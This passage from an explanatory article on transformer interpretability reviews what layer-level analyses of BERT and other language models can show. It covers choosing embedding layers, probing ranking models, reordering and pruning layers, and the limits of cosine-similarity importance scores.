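| Influence patterns | Derivatives | Separate node | Within each step | Yes | Yes: 75.4% of selected nodes |
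| Rollout and flow | Weights | Fixed at half | No | No | Cannot test it |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, 2020 | Weights and vector lengths | No | No | No | Cannot test it |
| Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021 | Weights and vector lengths | Measured | No | No | Yes: 81.2% comes from a position's own input |
| Brunner and colleagues' derivatives | Derivatives | Included | Included | No | Partly: a token is usually its own largest contributor, but mixing is strong overall |
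| GlobEnc | Weights and vector lengths | Both measured | Only through normalisation | No | Yes: measured shares work much better than a fixed half |
| ALTI | Closeness to the output | First one measured | No | No | Gives no separate figure |
| DecompX | Vectors, with weights held fixed | Both included | Approximated | Yes | Gives no separate figure |
| Path patching | Changes to chosen heads | Part of the route | Free to respond | Yes | Tests chosen routes, not shares |
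| Flow routes | Contribution of each head | Carries the vector that heads add to | – | – | No figure for BERT |
| Attribution graphs | Weights held fixed | Combined with attention in each edge | Replaced by features | Yes | No figure for BERT |

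## What are layer-level results still good for?

Layer scores can't show which route information took through a model, but they can still help with questions that don't depend on the route. For example, they can help a developer choose which layer's vectors to use in a search engine, or which layers to remove to make a model faster. Researchers also use layers to compare models that have few other parts in common.

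### Choosing which layer to use

Many systems use a language model only to turn texts into vectors, called embeddings, which they then compare or use to train a small classifier. Developers usually take the embeddings from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. Their models included BERT, the text generators Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which processes text without attention.

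On nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer did better than the last. The improvement averaged between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway up. Beating the last layer on nearly every task is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the last layer is compared with the best of all the others. If BERT-base's 12 layers were equally good and differed only by chance, the last would come first on about one task in 12. The averages over all the tasks are stronger evidence because chance differences mostly cancel out.

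Skean and colleagues link the result to compression. They measure how widely a text's token vectors spread by calculating an entropy:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy $S$ is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line, and $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, if they spread equally over four directions. In Pythia, the entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, perhaps because the model discards details irrelevant to the tasks. BERT's entropy stays high throughout, so compression is unlikely to be the main reason its middle layers do well.

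Training on masked words doesn't fully explain the middle layers' advantage either. BEiT, an image model, learns to reconstruct masked parts of pictures much as BERT fills in masked words, but its accuracy keeps rising towards the last layer. The advantage is well supported for language models, but its cause in BERT remains unclear.

### Using a probe's best layer in training

Layer profiles can also guide training. In *Probing BERT for Ranking Abilities*, Wallat, Beringer and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of BERT-base to rank texts by relevance to a search query, then probed each layer for named entities, coreference between query and text, similarity of meaning, and the text's BM25 score. BM25 is a standard formula that scores a text by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight.

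The probes did best on BM25 at layers 5 and 6, and on similarity of meaning at layer 4. The BM25 results declined slowly up to layer 11, then fell sharply at layer 12, which supplies the ranker's relevance score. BM25 was much easier to extract, as measured by description length, from the model fine-tuned on short passages than from ordinary BERT, but entities were no easier to find.

Wallat and colleagues then trained new rankers to predict both relevance and one of these properties. They always predicted relevance from layer 12 but attached the extra task to different layers. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each model ordered its top ten results on two test sets.

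| Extra task | Layer | 2019 test set | 2020 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.678 | 0.674 |
| BM25 | 5 | 0.682 | 0.680 |
| BM25 | 6 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| BM25 | 12 | 0.659 | 0.668 |
| Named entities | 4 | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| Named entities | 5 | 0.680 | 0.679 |
| Named entities | 12 | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| Similarity of meaning | 1 | 0.682 | 0.687 |
| Similarity of meaning | 4 | 0.682 | 0.677 |
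| Similarity of meaning | 12 | 0.669 | 0.683 |

Predicting BM25 from layer 5 or 6 improved the ranking slightly, while predicting it from layer 12 made the ranking worse, as the probe results suggested. The other two tasks didn't follow this pattern. For entities, layer 12 did better than layer 4 on one test set and worse on the other. For similarity of meaning, layer 1 did at least as well as layer 4, where the probes had done best. Most of the differences were small, and few of the improvements were statistically significant. A probe's best layer is a reasonable place to start, but a developer still has to compare it with others.

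### Skipping and reordering layers

Probes leave the model as it is. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, instead changed which layers run and in what order. They tested BERT-large and Llama 2, a text generator whose main version in the study has 32 layers. They kept the lowest and highest layers in place and altered the middle ones in six ways, listed here from least to most harmful:

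1. Run the middle layers in parallel on the same input, average their outputs, and feed the average back in, for three rounds.
2. Run them in random order.
3. Run them in reverse order.
4. Run them in parallel once.
5. Skip them.
6. Replace each of them with a copy of the centre layer.

With the first five changes, performance generally declined gradually as more layers were altered, but the copies soon reduced it to the level of guessing.

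Skip connections offer a likely explanation. Suppose that two neighbouring layers add $f$ and $g$ to a hidden state $x$, and leave out normalisation. The normal order and the reverse order give

$$x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$$

If neither layer responds much to what the other adds, the two results are nearly the same. Skipping the second layer loses $g$. Replacing it with a copy of the first loses $g$ and also adds something like $f$ a second time. Sun and colleagues found that repeated copies in Llama 2 pushed the hidden states away from those that later layers normally receive.

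The same reasoning suggests why repeating the parallel step helps. Averaging ten layers' outputs shrinks each layer's addition to a tenth, and each further round adds more. In Llama 2, the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as this would predict. Sun and colleagues also suggest that some layers may contribute only after others have prepared their input.

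These results rule out a strict pipeline in the middle of the network. If each layer could work only on the finished output of the one below, reversing the order should be disastrous. Order still matters somewhat, because reversing the layers does more damage than shuffling them randomly, which on average leaves half of all pairs in their original order. Order also matters more for some tasks than others. With its middle layers running in parallel, Llama 2 set up one word problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50.

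The BERT scores are averages over tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, so they can't show whether parsing comes before coreference. GLUE's usual procedure also fine-tunes BERT, which lets the model adapt to its new layer arrangement, so Sun and colleagues repeated the tests with BERT frozen and only an output layer trained. The three-round parallel version sometimes beat the unaltered model in both settings.

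Removing BERT's top layers tests more specifically whether meaning depends on them. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) found that removing the top half lowered scores by only 1 to 3 points on most GLUE tasks. Recognising paraphrased questions and judging sentence similarity suffered least, and the paraphrase score fell by 0.72 points. If BERT needed its top layers for meaning, one would expect these tasks to suffer most. However, paraphrases often share words, and fine-tuning may let lower layers compensate for the missing ones.

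The best layers to remove also depend on the task. *Greedy-layer Pruning* (2021) chose them one at a time by their effect on performance. For judging whether sentences are grammatical, it removed layers 12, 11, 10, 5, 1 and 6 of BERT, in that order, instead of the top six.

### When a small change matters

Testing every layer by removal takes time, so researchers often estimate a layer's importance from how much it changes its input. A common score is one minus the cosine similarity between the input vector $x$ and the output vector $y$:

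$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

A layer that leaves the vector's direction unchanged scores 0. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, showed that a layer with a score near 0 can still be essential. Their proof uses a construction like this one, with three layers and a hidden state of three entries:

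| Step | Hidden state | Score of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 1, 0) | – |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third entry | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first entry | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first entry to itself and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The model answers correctly if the first entry is larger than the second. Without layer 2, the final state is (0, 1, 0) and the answer is wrong. Layer 2 makes a tiny change that layer 3 amplifies, while layer 1 makes a large change that doesn't affect the answer.

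Similarly, layer 16 of OLMo, a text generator, has a low score, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Across the middle layers, the correlation between a layer's score and the damage from removing it was 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo. Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the score gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. With 28 layers to rank, random guessing would be wrong 96.4% of the time, so the score was barely better than chance at giving exact ranks. Matching exact ranks is a demanding test, but 53.6% of the ranks were wrong by a substantial margin.

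None of these models is BERT, but the warning applies to any measure based on the size of a change, including Kobayashi and colleagues' mixing ratio.

A layer's importance also varied by task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 cut accuracy by about 41% on mathematical instructions and about 1% on programming instructions. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss of accuracy directly. They removed a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, choosing what to remove separately for each task. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.5% with their method and to 59.5% with cosine similarity. Their method took 4.6 hours on average, while cosine similarity took about nine minutes.

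A short period of fine-tuning nearly erased this advantage. The two pruned models then scored 60.5 and 59.6 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and even removing layers at random gave competitive results. The BERT studies that fine-tune after removing layers may therefore understate how much the original model relied on those layers.

Removal tests still score layers one at a time, but Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can raise or lower the importance of another. If two layers can do the same job, removing either one may not harm the model, even though removing both may severely damage its performance.

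### Comparing whole models

Researchers can compare what happens halfway up BERT-base and a 32-layer text generator, even though a path through one has no exact counterpart in the other. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, made this kind of comparison across 31 models, using texts from 30 tasks. For each layer, they found the main directions in which the texts' vectors differ, then measured how those directions turn from layer to layer. On average, the sharpest turn came 56% of the way up in 13 embedding models with bidirectional attention like BERT's, 89% in 12 embedding models built on text generators, and 78% in six ordinary text generators.

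They also tested whether the total turn from the first layer to the last could identify good embedding models without labelled data. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the angles between the two layers' main directions, the distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_r^2}$$

Across 25 embedding models, this distance, $d$, had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with published task scores, and the correlation was significant for 28 of the 30 tasks. However, $d$ also grows with the number of directions. Turning 100 directions by the same angle gives ten times the distance of turning just one by that angle. Larger models may have more main directions as well as better scores, so the correlation could partly reflect model size.

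A measure that helps choose a model may not help choose a layer. Jiang and colleagues measured how well texts keep the same nearest neighbours from one layer to the next. Models whose later layers preserved neighbours well tended to score better (average correlation 0.58). But removing the layers that preserved neighbours best did more damage on average than removing layers at random, so a layer can leave the neighbours unchanged and still do something the model needs.

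### Which questions need paths?

Layers fix the order of computation, an advantage that no path method replaces. Layer 8 can't affect layer 7, so if a probe can decode the noun's number at the mask in layer 5, the information must have arrived by then, whatever route it took.

Layer scores also take little compute. A single pass over the data records every hidden state, and 13 probes cover all the layers of BERT-base for one property. By contrast, Lu and colleagues' search needs 121 influence scores to trace a single word of the farmer sentence.

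| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Which layer's vectors work best for a new task? | Test each layer on that task |
| By which layer can a property be decoded at a given word? | Probe that word's position at each layer |
| Can the model do without layer 8? | Remove it and measure accuracy |
| Do two models develop their vectors at similar relative depths? | Compare their layer profiles |
| Which word did the information come from? | Trace or block paths between positions |
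| Did it arrive through attention or a skip connection? | Trace paths through both components |
| Do a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 8 work together? | Change the path between them |

Layer results can also narrow a search for paths. Lasri and colleagues' removal experiments suggest that grammatical number moves from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8. A researcher looking for the attention heads that carry it could start with the 72 in those layers instead of all 144 in BERT-base.
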